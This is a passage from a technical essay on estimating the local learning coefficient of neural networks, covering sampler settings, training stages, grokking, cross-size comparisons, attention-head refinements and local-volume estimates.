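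Lau and colleagues call their one-weight model contrived because its weight only blends two prewritten functions, while the weights of a neural network define the algorithm itself. They suggest that a network's weights are closer to "source code" than to "tuning constants", and that for neural networks the LLC could be model-independent in some way. They offer this as an intuition and a direction for research.

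There is a partial argument that a function filling a large share of weight space can be approximated by a short program. Suppose we can describe the architecture with a short program. We can extend that program to list the functions the network can represent, to within some tolerance, and give each a code based on its share of weight space. A function that fills a thousandth of the space then has a close approximation whose program is about 10 bits longer than the basic program. This argument requires a simple architecture, so it doesn't apply to the lookup-table model, whose architecture already contains the table.

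This argument depends on the whole volume at a given tolerance, including the constant factor that λ leaves out. Its converse does not hold, since a function with a short program can still occupy very little volume.

In deep linear networks, λ does not agree exactly with program length. In the 10-10-10 network, λ depends only on the rank of the true matrix. The identity matrix and a matrix of 100 random entries both have rank 10, so both have λ = 50. But a one-line program can produce the identity matrix, while the random matrix takes about 1,600 bits at 16 bits per entry. The agreement is better across ranks, because matrices that are simpler in the coarser sense of having lower rank also have lower λ, with 37.5 for the zero matrix and 42 for rank 2. Perhaps λ reflects some kinds of regularity, such as unused directions, but not others, such as repeated or round numbers.

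The number of weights a transformer needs for a program of a given length may depend on where the program is stored. Shaw and colleagues considered storing it in the MLP weights instead of the learned tokens. In their construction, the number of weights grew as the square of the program's length, and the matrices were hard to compress by factorization. A better construction may exist.

The parity networks would make a good test of the conjecture. Researchers could estimate the LLC of the hand-built network and of the trained ones with the same sampler settings. If the hand-built network had the lowest estimate, that would support it for at least one task where we know a short program exists.

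Murfet doubts that description length will turn out to be the right account of neural networks' biases. In a comment on his essay, he guesses that they are "much more interesting and complex" than that. He considers it unknown whether training favours error correction, but suggests "backup heads" as a possible example. These are attention heads in a transformer that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it.

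## Comparing values within one architecture: training stages and training settings

The LLC depends on the architecture and its estimate depends on the sampler, so the comparison researchers defend most often keeps both fixed. They estimate the LLC for copies of one network, using the same data and sampler settings, and vary one thing, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. Lau and colleagues cannot check their estimates for practical networks against true values, but they find the estimates useful for comparing "models with shared context".

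### What has to stay the same

Comparing estimates within one architecture assumes that the estimator's error is the same for every network, either as a fixed amount or as a fixed proportion. If every estimate is 1,000 too low, the differences between them are still right, and if every estimate is a hundredth of the true value, the ranking and the ratios are still right. Using the same estimator settings doesn't guarantee that the error will be the same, because it also depends on the shape of the loss around each network.

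Suppose network A has 100 directions with curvature 1, network B has 60 directions with curvature 100, and all their other directions are flat. Then λ is 50 for A and 30 for B. With perfect sampling on a quadratic loss and a curvature threshold γ/(nβ) of 0.01, the estimates are 49.5 for A and 30 for B. With a threshold of 10, they are 4.5 and 27, so B's estimate is six times A's even though B has the lower λ.

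Curvature can also change during training while the function stays the same. Many networks normalize the output of each layer, so doubling the weights that feed into the normalization doesn't change the function but divides their curvature by four. If this happened to all of A's weights, its estimate at a threshold of 0.25 would fall from 40 to 25 with no change in λ. Weights often grow or shrink during training, and the learning rate and weight penalty affect how much.

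A difference between two networks is more trustworthy if it keeps its sign when we raise and lower the threshold tenfold. Recording the size of the weights next to each estimate also helps.

### Training settings for an image network

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 images with different training settings. They varied one setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds:

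| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Training steps | Sampler step size | Sampler steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024, doubling each time | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
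| L2 penalty | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | Learning rate 0.0005, momentum 0.9 | 15,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 |
| L2 penalty | Same values | Learning rate 0.001, no momentum | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 |

Momentum carries part of each update into the next, and the L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the training loss. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 in the estimator throughout and discarded the first 90% of each chain.

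Lau and colleagues found that networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated local learning coefficients and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them. The learning-rate and batch-size experiments gave very similar results when repeated with a momentum of 0.9. Networks trained with a stronger L2 penalty also had lower estimates. The paper reports these results with 95% confidence intervals.

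The first three settings are related, so the three experiments may all have varied the same quantity, the amount of noise in training. To a good approximation, this noise depends on the effective learning rate divided by the batch size, and momentum μ multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − μ). The batch-size experiment also changed how often the network saw each image, because the number of steps was fixed. The network went through the training set 32 times at a batch size of 16 and about 2,000 times at 1,024.

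The sampler settings were the same within each experiment but not across all of them. With 50,000 images and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600 and the threshold γ/(nβ) is about 0.0002, but the chains were too short to settle in weakly curved directions. After 3,000 steps on a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature 0.26 makes half of its full contribution to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.01 makes less than 3%. In the L2 experiments, the chains were shorter and the steps smaller, so a direction needs a curvature of about 1.6 to make half of its full contribution. Estimates from the L2 experiments are therefore not comparable with the others, even though the network and the data are the same.

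Since the chain length sets the effective threshold here, anything that changes the curvature can change the estimate. There are at least two ways in which a higher learning rate could lower the curvature without making the function simpler:

- In its standard form, ResNet18 normalizes the output of each convolution. A plain gradient step in such a layer is perpendicular to the weights, so it always lengthens them, and larger steps lengthen them more.
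- When a classifier already labels every training image correctly, it can keep reducing the cross-entropy by becoming more confident. The curvature of the loss is roughly proportional to the remaining doubt, so a network that cuts its doubt from 1% to 0.1% becomes about ten times flatter. Faster training could get further along this path.

Neither effect explains the L2 results, because a penalty keeps the weights small and the network less confident, which should raise the curvature. But the penalty affects the estimate in another way, because Lau and colleagues trained with it but left it out of the estimator's loss. At the trained weights, the plain cross-entropy can still fall if the weights grow, so the sampler can reach a lower loss than it started with. A stronger penalty leaves more room for the loss to fall, which lowers the estimate.

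These explanations are compatible with Lau and colleagues' preferred explanation, that stronger implicit regularization leads to simpler networks. The agreement with test accuracy supports their view, but flatter minima often have better test accuracy too, so this agreement doesn't distinguish λ from curvature.

Lau and colleagues also ran an experiment with a clearer expected result. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to minimize the free energy of the neighbourhood around the weights, defined with the same Gaussian pull as in the estimator. They trained a ReLU network with about 1.9 million weights on MNIST 80 times with this optimizer and 80 times with ordinary gradient descent. The estimates were around 1,000 with both optimizers, but lower with entropy-SGD. They varied little between runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimator can therefore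 detect a change that an optimizer was built to produce.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

To follow the LLC through training, researchers have to estimate it at checkpoints where the loss is still falling. The LLC is undefined at those checkpoints, but the estimator still returns a number.

Suppose the pull is weak and the chain runs long enough to forget where it started. The average loss of the samples is then about the same whether the chain starts at the checkpoint w or at a nearby minimum w*. Only the loss that we subtract differs, so

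λ̂(w) ≈ λ̂(w*) − nβ (L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

The estimate at the checkpoint is too low by nβ times the difference between the loss there and the loss at the minimum. If that difference is 0.05 nats, the estimate is 230 too low with the nβ of 4,600 used for ResNet18, and 1.5 too low with the nβ of 30 used for Pythia.

A negative estimate means that the samples had a lower average loss than the checkpoint. At nβ = 4,600, an estimate of −50 corresponds to a loss about 0.01 nats lower. The chain has acted partly as further training, so the estimate is not a usable measure of complexity. A small positive estimate can have the same problem, because the drop in loss lowers the estimate even when it stays above zero. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand from the ResNet18 results. They say these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars, but this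 filtering leaves in estimates that were too low and still positive.

A stronger pull reduces the error by keeping the chain from travelling down the slope. In nearly flat directions on a quadratic loss, the slope lowers the estimate by

(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

where g is the gradient at the checkpoint. With nβ = 30 and a gradient of length 1, this is 180 at γ = 5 and 3 at γ = 300. It explains why Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the localization was strong enough.

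A strong pull stabilizes the estimates but also hides weakly curved directions. Lau and colleagues warn that a very large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss. When estimates are negative, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain. That advice suits a network close to a minimum. For a network in the middle of training, a longer chain with a weak pull has more time to reach lower loss, so the two recommendations conflict.

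Some evidence suggests that being a moderate distance from a minimum does little harm to the estimate. On deep linear networks, the estimates stayed accurate at weights found by gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues also cite an earlier study of small autoencoders in which the estimator gave reliable results throughout training. Early checkpoints of a language model may be much further from any minimum. For those checkpoints, the estimate is best read as the average rise in loss when we disturb the weights, minus any reduction in loss from the sampler continuing the training.

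### Plateaus and developmental stages

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. One transformer was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million weights, trained on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, the model has to infer a hidden linear rule from the input-output pairs in a sequence and predict the next output.

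They smoothed each curve of estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. Wherever the slope was close to zero, they marked a boundary between stages. They then measured the models' behaviour and internal structure to see what changed in each stage:

| Model and stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
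| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use token positions |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Language 5 | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
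| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many normalization weights go to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | None found |

Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The estimated local learning coefficient fell during the language model's third training stage and the regression model's third and fourth.

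The boundaries are based on an analogy with Bayesian learning. As data accumulate, the posterior can stay near one minimum for a while and then move quickly to another. A plateau in the estimate would correspond to a period of staying near one minimum. Hoogland and colleagues expect such transitions to be more gradual in larger models, with only brief plateaus between them.

The stage boundaries match the changes in the models well but not exactly. As expected, the language model came closest to predicting from the current token alone around the end of the first stage. But the heads that attend to the previous token kept developing through both the third and fourth stages, so the boundary between those stages doesn't mark the completion of a structure. Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries before looking for changes, and they describe the match as rough. Other training seeds gave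 similar divisions. In the regression model, statistics of the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries, which suggests that the learning coefficient estimates contain information those statistics don't.

A plateau can also have less interesting causes. A curve that rises and then falls is flat at its peak, so every change of direction produces a boundary whether or not the network settled near a minimum. Two changes can cancel, for example if the network becomes more complex while its weights grow and its curvature falls. The estimate can also reach its ceiling, which for language models at nβ = 30 is a few hundred. We can check for this by raising nβ and seeing whether the plateau remains.

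### What a rise can mean

According to the free energy formula, a more accurate network with a higher λ becomes a better choice than a less accurate one with a lower λ once there is enough data. A rising estimate of λ with a falling loss is consistent with this, because the data then constrain more directions in parameter space.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the account on two solutions they could identify. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. Each sequence used a hidden rule of 8 numbers, called a task. The number of tasks, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run had unlimited tasks. A model can either memorize the M tasks and work out which one applies, or use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. Memorizing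 gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

Models trained on up to M = 128 tasks ended near the memorizing solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. The models with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions. For M from 16 to 128, the models first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorizing solution, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

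Carroll and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss and complexity of the two solutions. With few tasks, memorizing is simpler and more accurate, so the models learn it directly. With an intermediate number, ridge regression is simpler but memorizing is more accurate, so the models learn ridge regression first and switch to memorizing later. With many tasks, memorizing improves accuracy too little for the models to switch before training ends. In the earlier example of two minima whose LLCs differ by 50, cutting the loss difference from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the switch from about 670,000 examples to about 8 million.

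The LLC estimates partly support the explanation. Among fully trained models that memorized, the estimate rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression at around the values of M where models began to approach ridge before memorizing. Above M = 32 it unexpectedly levelled off, which Carroll and colleagues suggest could mean that the networks memorized incompletely.

But these estimates come from different models at the end of training, so they do not show the estimate rising within one run as the model moves from ridge regression to memorizing. The value for ridge regression comes from models trained on many tasks, whereas the explanation depends on its value on data with an intermediate number of tasks. The two could differ because λ depends on the data. The formula also implies that every model should eventually leave ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues saw no sign of this above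 the threshold and could not tell whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

The estimate can also rise just because the loss falls, without any extra information in the weights. Suppose we track a language model through training with the sampler settings used for Pythia, and at every checkpoint the sampler moves the weights so far that the loss reaches about 6 nats. If the trained model's own loss falls from 3 nats to 2.5, then at nβ = 30 the estimate rises from 90 to 105, however the model achieved its lower loss. Plotting the average loss of the samples next to the estimate would show how much of the rise comes from this effect.

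Large gradients have a similar effect early in training. They lower the estimate, as in the formula for checkpoints that are not minima. As the gradients shrink, this effect fades, and the estimate can rise even if λ at the nearest minimum stays the same.

### What a fall can mean

A fall in the estimate suggests that the network has become simpler. Hoogland and colleagues' clearest structural evidence of this is in the regression model, where a large share of the weights in the last normalization layer went to zero. Other weights then had no effect on the output, which would lower λ as well as λ̂. They conjecture that this explains part of the fall. For the language model's third stage, they suggest only that interactions between heads may be involved.

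A network that becomes simpler may generalize better or worse, depending on what it stopped representing and on the test data. As the regression model's estimate fell, its predictions improved on typical sequences and got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, ridge regression had the lower complexity and worked on new tasks. In the ResNet18 experiments, lower estimates went with better test accuracy.

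The simple version of the Bayesian account doesn't predict falls in λ, since more data shift the balance towards accuracy and higher λ. A fall is still possible between two minima with the same loss. A large constant term can delay the advantage of the minimum with lower λ, as it did for code lengths, so the posterior would favour the more complex minimum first and the simpler one later. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theoretical account of falling estimates an open problem.

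### Grokking

The best-known case of apparent simplification is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data quickly and starts to generalize only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trains small networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The main experiment uses p = 53 and trains on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. The paper trains 100 copies from different random seeds and estimates the LLC from the training data alone, with nβ = 30 and γ = 5.

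Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated local learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. Higher learning rates gave lower peaks and a shorter delay before generalization. The pattern also appeared with other values of p, hidden-layer sizes, learning rates and weight penalties.

The dataset never changed, so sample size cannot explain when the switch happened. The study therefore uses the theory only to predict which solution the posterior should favor, and leaves the timing to be explained by the dynamics of gradient descent.

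Its formulas for λ do not clearly predict the fall either, so the evidence for it comes from the estimates. For this network, the formula for the memorizing solution gives a value between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives about 80,900. These values would imply that λ rises at the transition, but they describe different models, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed and so leaves out two thirds of the network. The generalizing value would also be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct hidden units. Each distinct unit adds 79, so the value drops below 27,100 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 units are distinct.

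Weight decay, a small penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, could also explain a falling estimate. In this network, we can double a hidden unit's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by four without changing the function. Weight decay rebalances the two layers to make their combined size smaller, which can reduce the curvature. The estimate would then fall even if the network computed the same function throughout. We could test this by rescaling the units of a single checkpoint and repeating the estimate.

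The Hessian trace gives some evidence against a purely curvature-based explanation. The trace and λ̂ rose and fell together until the end of the transition. The trace then started to rise again while λ̂ kept falling and later levelled off, so λ̂ is not just a rescaled trace, at least in this phase. A network can produce this pattern by constraining fewer directions more sharply. For example, if 400 directions with curvature 1 become 100 directions with curvature 6, the trace rises from 400 to 600, but λ̂ falls from 171 to 49, assuming perfect sampling at the study's settings.

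Compressed size can serve as a check that needs no sampler. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity as its file size after lossy compression. Because the file and its decompressor together form a program that reproduces the compressed network, this size gives an upper bound on the compressed network's Kolmogorov complexity. The bound rose while networks memorized and fell when they generalized. Without regularization, the bound also rose during memorization, but the networks never found a low-complexity solution or generalized.

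Both measures rise during memorization and fall around generalization. The results come from separate studies, so they don't establish that the peaks coincide or that the falls are similar in size. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity fall together during grokking, but leaves the connection with quantities from singular learning theory to future work.

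Regularization could also explain some of the agreement. Weight decay makes weights smaller and removes unneeded ones, which can both shrink a compressed file and lower an LLC estimate.

A direct comparison would be most informative after the transition, when the estimate falls and the trace rises. A higher trace means rounding the weights increases the loss more. In the example with 100 sharper directions, keeping the same loss would take a grid about 1.2 times finer, or 0.3 more bits per weight. A compressor that only rounds the weights would therefore produce a larger file, while one that also exploits the 300 directions that no longer matter might produce a smaller one.

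## Comparing values across model sizes and architectures

We can compare the true coefficients of networks of different sizes, because each one multiplies log n in the length of a code for the same data. It is much less clear whether we can compare their estimates, because the networks share only the data. Checkpoints of one network also share an architecture, so some of the errors in their estimates may cancel.

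### What the free energy allows

Suppose two architectures model the same n examples. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F₁ − F₂ ≈ n(L₁ − L₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂) log n

plus terms that grow more slowly. L₁ and L₂ are the lowest losses that the two architectures can reach, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their global learning coefficients. The parameter counts do not appear, so the coefficients need no adjustment for size. The two models do have to predict the same outputs, with examples counted in the same way. Language models with different tokenizers split a text into different numbers of tokens, so for them we would have to count in documents or characters.

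Deep linear networks provide an example with known values. Suppose the true matrix is 10 × 10 and has rank 3, but its third direction is so weak that leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.0001 nats per example. A 10-10-10 network can represent the matrix exactly, and Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 44 and m = 2. A 10-2-10 network can reach only the best rank-2 approximation. Near that approximation the loss is quadratic in the 36 free parameters of a rank-2 matrix, so λ = 18.

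The narrow network therefore loses 0.0001n nats in accuracy and saves about 26 log n in complexity. It is ahead by about 257 nats at a million examples, but the wide network is ahead by about 584 at ten million. The two are tied at about 3.9 million examples.

A larger model can also have the lower coefficient. A straight line is a regular model with two parameters, its slope and intercept, so λ = 1. For a network with one input, three tanh units, one output and six weights, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives an upper bound of 5/6 on λ when the true output is zero. At a million examples, the network's complexity term is therefore at least 2.3 nats smaller than the line's. The paper offers its bounds partly for this kind of model comparison.

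The formula leaves out constant terms, which can exceed the difference in λ log n when the networks are large. For two trained networks, we also have only local coefficients. Lau and colleagues show that restricting the prior to a ball around w* changes the constant by the logarithm of the ball's prior volume. That logarithm can be far larger for a network with more weights.

### The sampler changes with the size of the model

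An estimate depends on the step size and length of the sampling chain as well as on the network. Urdshals and colleagues used smaller steps and shorter chains for the larger Pythia models. Multiplying the step size by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far the weights can spread in a flat direction. This product is 0.2 for Pythia-14M and 0.0003 for Pythia-6.9B, a ratio of almost 700.

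A chain that travels a shorter distance misses more of the weakly curved directions. Suppose, ignoring the preconditioner, that both models had 200 directions with curvature 10 and were flat in all others. A perfect sampler would return 50 for each. The sampler for Pythia-14M would return about 59, because its steps are slightly too large, and the sampler for Pythia-6.9B would have reached only about 8 by the end of its chain. We would wrongly conclude that the larger model was seven times simpler. Preconditioning changes these figures, but nobody has shown that it removes the bias.

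Estimates can be accurate even when the step size changes with the size of the model. Lau and colleagues also changed it for deep linear networks with a thousand to a hundred million weights, and their estimates matched the exact values. But their product of step size and chain length varied only fivefold across that range, and the chains were long enough to settle in the directions that mattered.

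A second bias comes from differences in loss between the trained models. Larger models usually have a lower loss, which can raise the estimate by itself, as it can between checkpoints.

The Pythia estimates stay in the hundreds while model size grows about 500-fold. The sampler's settings alone could produce this pattern, so it does not show that effective dimension hardly grows with size.

### The scale of the weights

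The estimator pulls every weight towards w* with the same strength γ, regardless of the weight's size. At γ = 300, a weight that the loss does not constrain varies with a standard deviation of 0.058, which is small relative to a weight of 1 but nearly six times the size of a weight of 0.01. Developers often initialize wider layers with smaller weights, in proportion to one over the square root of the width. At the same γ, the weights of a layer sixteen times wider can then move four times further relative to their size.

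The loss ½(ab − 1)², which we used to compare rounding with the Hessian trace, has λ = ½ wherever ab = 1, but its curvature there, a² + b², depends on the scale of the weights. With a threshold γ/(nβ) of 10, the quadratic formula gives:

| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |
| True λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate at threshold 10 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Estimate at threshold 0.001 | 0.4998 | 0.5000 |

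At the higher threshold the estimates differ more than fivefold, and at the lower one the difference almost disappears.

This seems to contradict an experiment by Lau and colleagues, which Furman and Lau had reported earlier. In a small ReLU network, they divided the weights and biases of one layer by α and multiplied the weights of the next layer by α, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimated LLC did not change beyond statistical error as they varied α over eight orders of magnitude.

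The experiment differs from the example because Lau and colleagues set the preconditioner by hand, using the value of α. If a weight is ten times smaller, its noise should be ten times smaller too, and a preconditioner built from α can make this correction. The sampler then repeats the run on the original network in different units. They say that in practice the preconditioner would have to be learned from the chain, and that they did not test invariance in general.

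Second, the result holds only if the pull is weak or also changes with α. A preconditioner that adjusts the steps and the noise together, as in Furman and Lau's version of the sampler, changes how fast the chain reaches its target distribution but does not change that distribution. With a threshold of 10, a perfectly preconditioned chain would therefore still return 0.08 and 0.45. Lau and colleagues do not give the value of γ for the experiment. Their description also leaves the preconditioner out of the noise and applies α² to the layer they divided by α, where the correct factor is 1/α². These are probably errors in the write-up, but they make it harder to tell what the experiment tested.

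Hitchcock and Hoogland use the exact invariance to find the LLC of a solution in a deep linear network. They change the bases between its layers, which leaves the LLC the same, until the matrices have a simple form for which there is a formula. Researchers could test the estimator against this formula by sampling at several such solutions with one fixed γ.

Even a hand-built preconditioner is not enough to compare values between two different architectures. A factor of α relates two versions of one ReLU network, but no change of coordinates turns a network with a million weights into one with a billion. Measuring every weight in units of its typical size, as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia's components, puts both networks on a common scale, though that scale is chosen by convention.

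### Dividing by the number of weights

One possible correction for size is to divide the estimated λ by the parameter count d. The ratio λ/d appears in Urdshals and colleagues' formula for bits per weight, and 2λ/d, which lies between 0 and 1, is the effective dimension as a fraction of the parameter count.

Adding weights that have no effect shows the problem. Completely flat directions add nothing to λ, but they increase d, so both ratios fall. The following networks all compute the same 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2:

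| Network | d | λ | 2λ/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-2-10 | 40 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 10-10-10-10 | 300 | 39.5 | 0.26 |
| 10-10-10 | 200 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 10-10-10 with 200 unused weights | 400 | 42 | 0.21 |
| Single matrix | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |

The 10-2-10 network has by far the lowest λ but the second-highest ratio 2λ/d. The network with unused weights has the lowest ratio, although it is no simpler than the one without them. We should therefore use λ to compare complexity. The ratio measures how much of an architecture's capacity the data constrain.

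For the Pythia models, the ratio 2λ̂/d would mostly reflect d, the number of weights. An estimate of 300 gives a ratio of about 0.00004 for 14 million weights and 0.00000009 for 6.9 billion. The ratio would fall steeply with model size even if the estimates carried no information about the models.

Different settings can also distort the ratio. For Lau and colleagues' ReLU network on MNIST, 2λ̂/d is about 0.1%. They also trained a transformer with 3.36 million weights on text in ten separate runs. The estimates were very stable between runs, and they were again a tiny fraction of the parameter count. But the MNIST threshold was about 0.018, with the usual β = 1/log n. For the transformer, they used β = 1/log 100 and γ = 100, which gives a threshold of about 4.6 if 100 is also the n in nβ. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 would then contribute 0.42 to the MNIST estimate and 0.01 to the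 transformer's.

A third option is to give each component its own value by varying only that component's weights. These values do not add up to the value for the whole network. For ½(ab − 1)², varying a alone, b alone, or both gives ½ each time, so the sum is too high. For products such as a²b⁴, the sum is too low, since each weight alone gives 0. An average per component can therefore change just because we divided the network differently.

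### Comparing attention heads of equal size

Comparing values for components is more useful when the components have the same size and belong to the same model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compares heads this way in the two-layer attention-only transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The researchers vary the weights of one head, hold all other weights at their trained values and measure how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. They estimate this rate with the usual sampler, discarding the part of each step that would change any other weight, and call the result the weight-refined LLC.

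The curves for the heads looked similar early in training and then separated. The researchers had already classified the heads by behaviour into those that attend to the previous token, those that attend to the current token, and induction heads. They call the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences. Clustering the curves by shape, without the labels, recovered the same types.

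In the second layer, heads with higher final values had memorized more of these sequences, while heads with lower values followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. The order of the estimates therefore matches intuition about how long a description of each head would be.

The researchers say they have reason to believe that the order of the values is right, but they do not claim that the absolute values are accurate. Equal size and shared settings support the order but don't guarantee it, because two heads can compute the same function with different curvature if one has larger weights in one matrix and smaller weights in the next. The strongest evidence for the order is the count of memorized sequences, since it comes from the model's predictions and not from the sampler.

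The researchers also used this method to vary the data instead of the weights, estimating each head's value on computer code. They expected multigram heads to matter less there and induction heads to matter more, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. The estimates moved as expected. Two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. When the researchers removed each of the two in turn, the predictions that worsened most without the higher-valued head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other.

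They also replaced the text with data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can represent only the simpler patterns. The values for ordinary and generated data were similar at first, then diverged while heads that attend to the previous token were developing. The researchers interpret the divergence as a relative loss of information about simple patterns, as heads in different layers begin to jointly represent more complex ones.

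These changes help show what the heads do, but they may not be changes in λ. Suppose code makes up a fraction p of the training data, and the trained weights are a local minimum of the loss both on code and on the rest. Then the excess loss on all the data is at least p times the excess loss on code. Any nearby weights with excess loss below ε on all the data therefore have excess loss below ε/p on code, so as ε shrinks, the low-loss volume for code shrinks no faster than the volume for all the data. The factor p affects only the constant, so λ on code cannot exceed λ on all the data.

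The estimates for induction heads were nevertheless higher on code, which a finite threshold can explain. If a pattern is ten times more common in code, the curvature of a direction can rise from 1 to 10. At a threshold of 10, that direction's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.045 to 0.25, while its contribution to λ is ½ in both cases. Alternatively, the weights may not be a minimum for code alone, in which case λ on code is undefined. The refined estimates are therefore best read as measures of how strongly a head affects the loss on each kind of data.

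### Measuring the volume at a fixed tolerance

If the estimates really depend on a finite tolerance, one option is to measure the volume itself instead of the exponent λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for a "local volume", the region around the trained weights where the network behaves almost the same, within a chosen tolerance. It estimates the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in this region. The negative logarithm of this probability is a description length relative to the initialization, and it includes the constant factor that λ omits.

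Scherlis and Belrose measure the change in behaviour by the divergence from the trained network's own predictions instead of by the loss. This divergence is zero at the trained weights w* and never negative, so w* does not have to be a local minimum of the loss and the method needs no pull towards it. They also want to compare networks that are far apart, such as ones that generalize well and badly, and to get results from few samples.

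Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction from the trained weights and search for the distance r at which the divergence first reaches the tolerance.
2. Repeat this for many directions. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d.
3. Replace ordinary volume with the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network, because regions with completely flat directions would otherwise be infinite.
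4. Sample flatter directions more often and correct for the difference. For large networks, the Adam optimizer's running averages of squared gradients show which directions are likely to be flat.

The average is very hard to estimate because rare long directions dominate it. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 0.01. A ball with the same volume has radius 0.1, but the distance from the ellipsoid's center to its boundary in a typical random direction is about 0.014. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude. Overestimates are very unlikely, so Scherlis and Belrose treat their result as a lower bound and consider larger estimates more accurate.

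"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" tests three networks: a small one with 4,810 weights trained on handwritten digits, an image network with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia-31M. For Pythia, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, while storing the network at 16 bits per weight would take less than half the space. The estimated volume is only a lower bound, so the true description length could be much shorter. The Gaussian prior also lengthens the description by giving low probability to weights that have grown far beyond their initial size.

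The order of the estimates was more plausible. Pythia's volume shrank during training, as we would expect if the network was storing more information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" version of the image network, with an extra loss term that encouraged poor performance on held-out images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, at about the time it began to generalize much worse. The difference appeared even when they measured the volume using only ordinary images.

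When they varied the tolerance ε, the volume of Pythia's region scaled roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would in a regular model. LLC estimates would imply a lower exponent. The researchers suggest that the exponent is higher because the divergence may be less singular than the training loss and because the Gaussian prior limits the flat directions.

The sampling method may also be responsible. For the loss w₁², with both weights between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. But in almost every direction r is proportional to √ε, so r² is proportional to ε, as in a regular model with two weights. Only directions nearly parallel to the strip reach the edge of the square, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ they make up fewer than one in 10,000. A sample of 100 directions would usually miss them. The method could therefore find an exponent of d/2 even if the true volume had a much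 lower one.

The local volume also lacks the invariance that makes λ attractive. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute ab = 1, but under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the density is e⁴⁹ times higher at the first. The second therefore has a far smaller local volume at a strict tolerance. Ordinary volume has the same problem in real layers. If a layer has a million more incoming weights than outgoing ones, halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones adds a million bits to the description length without changing the function.

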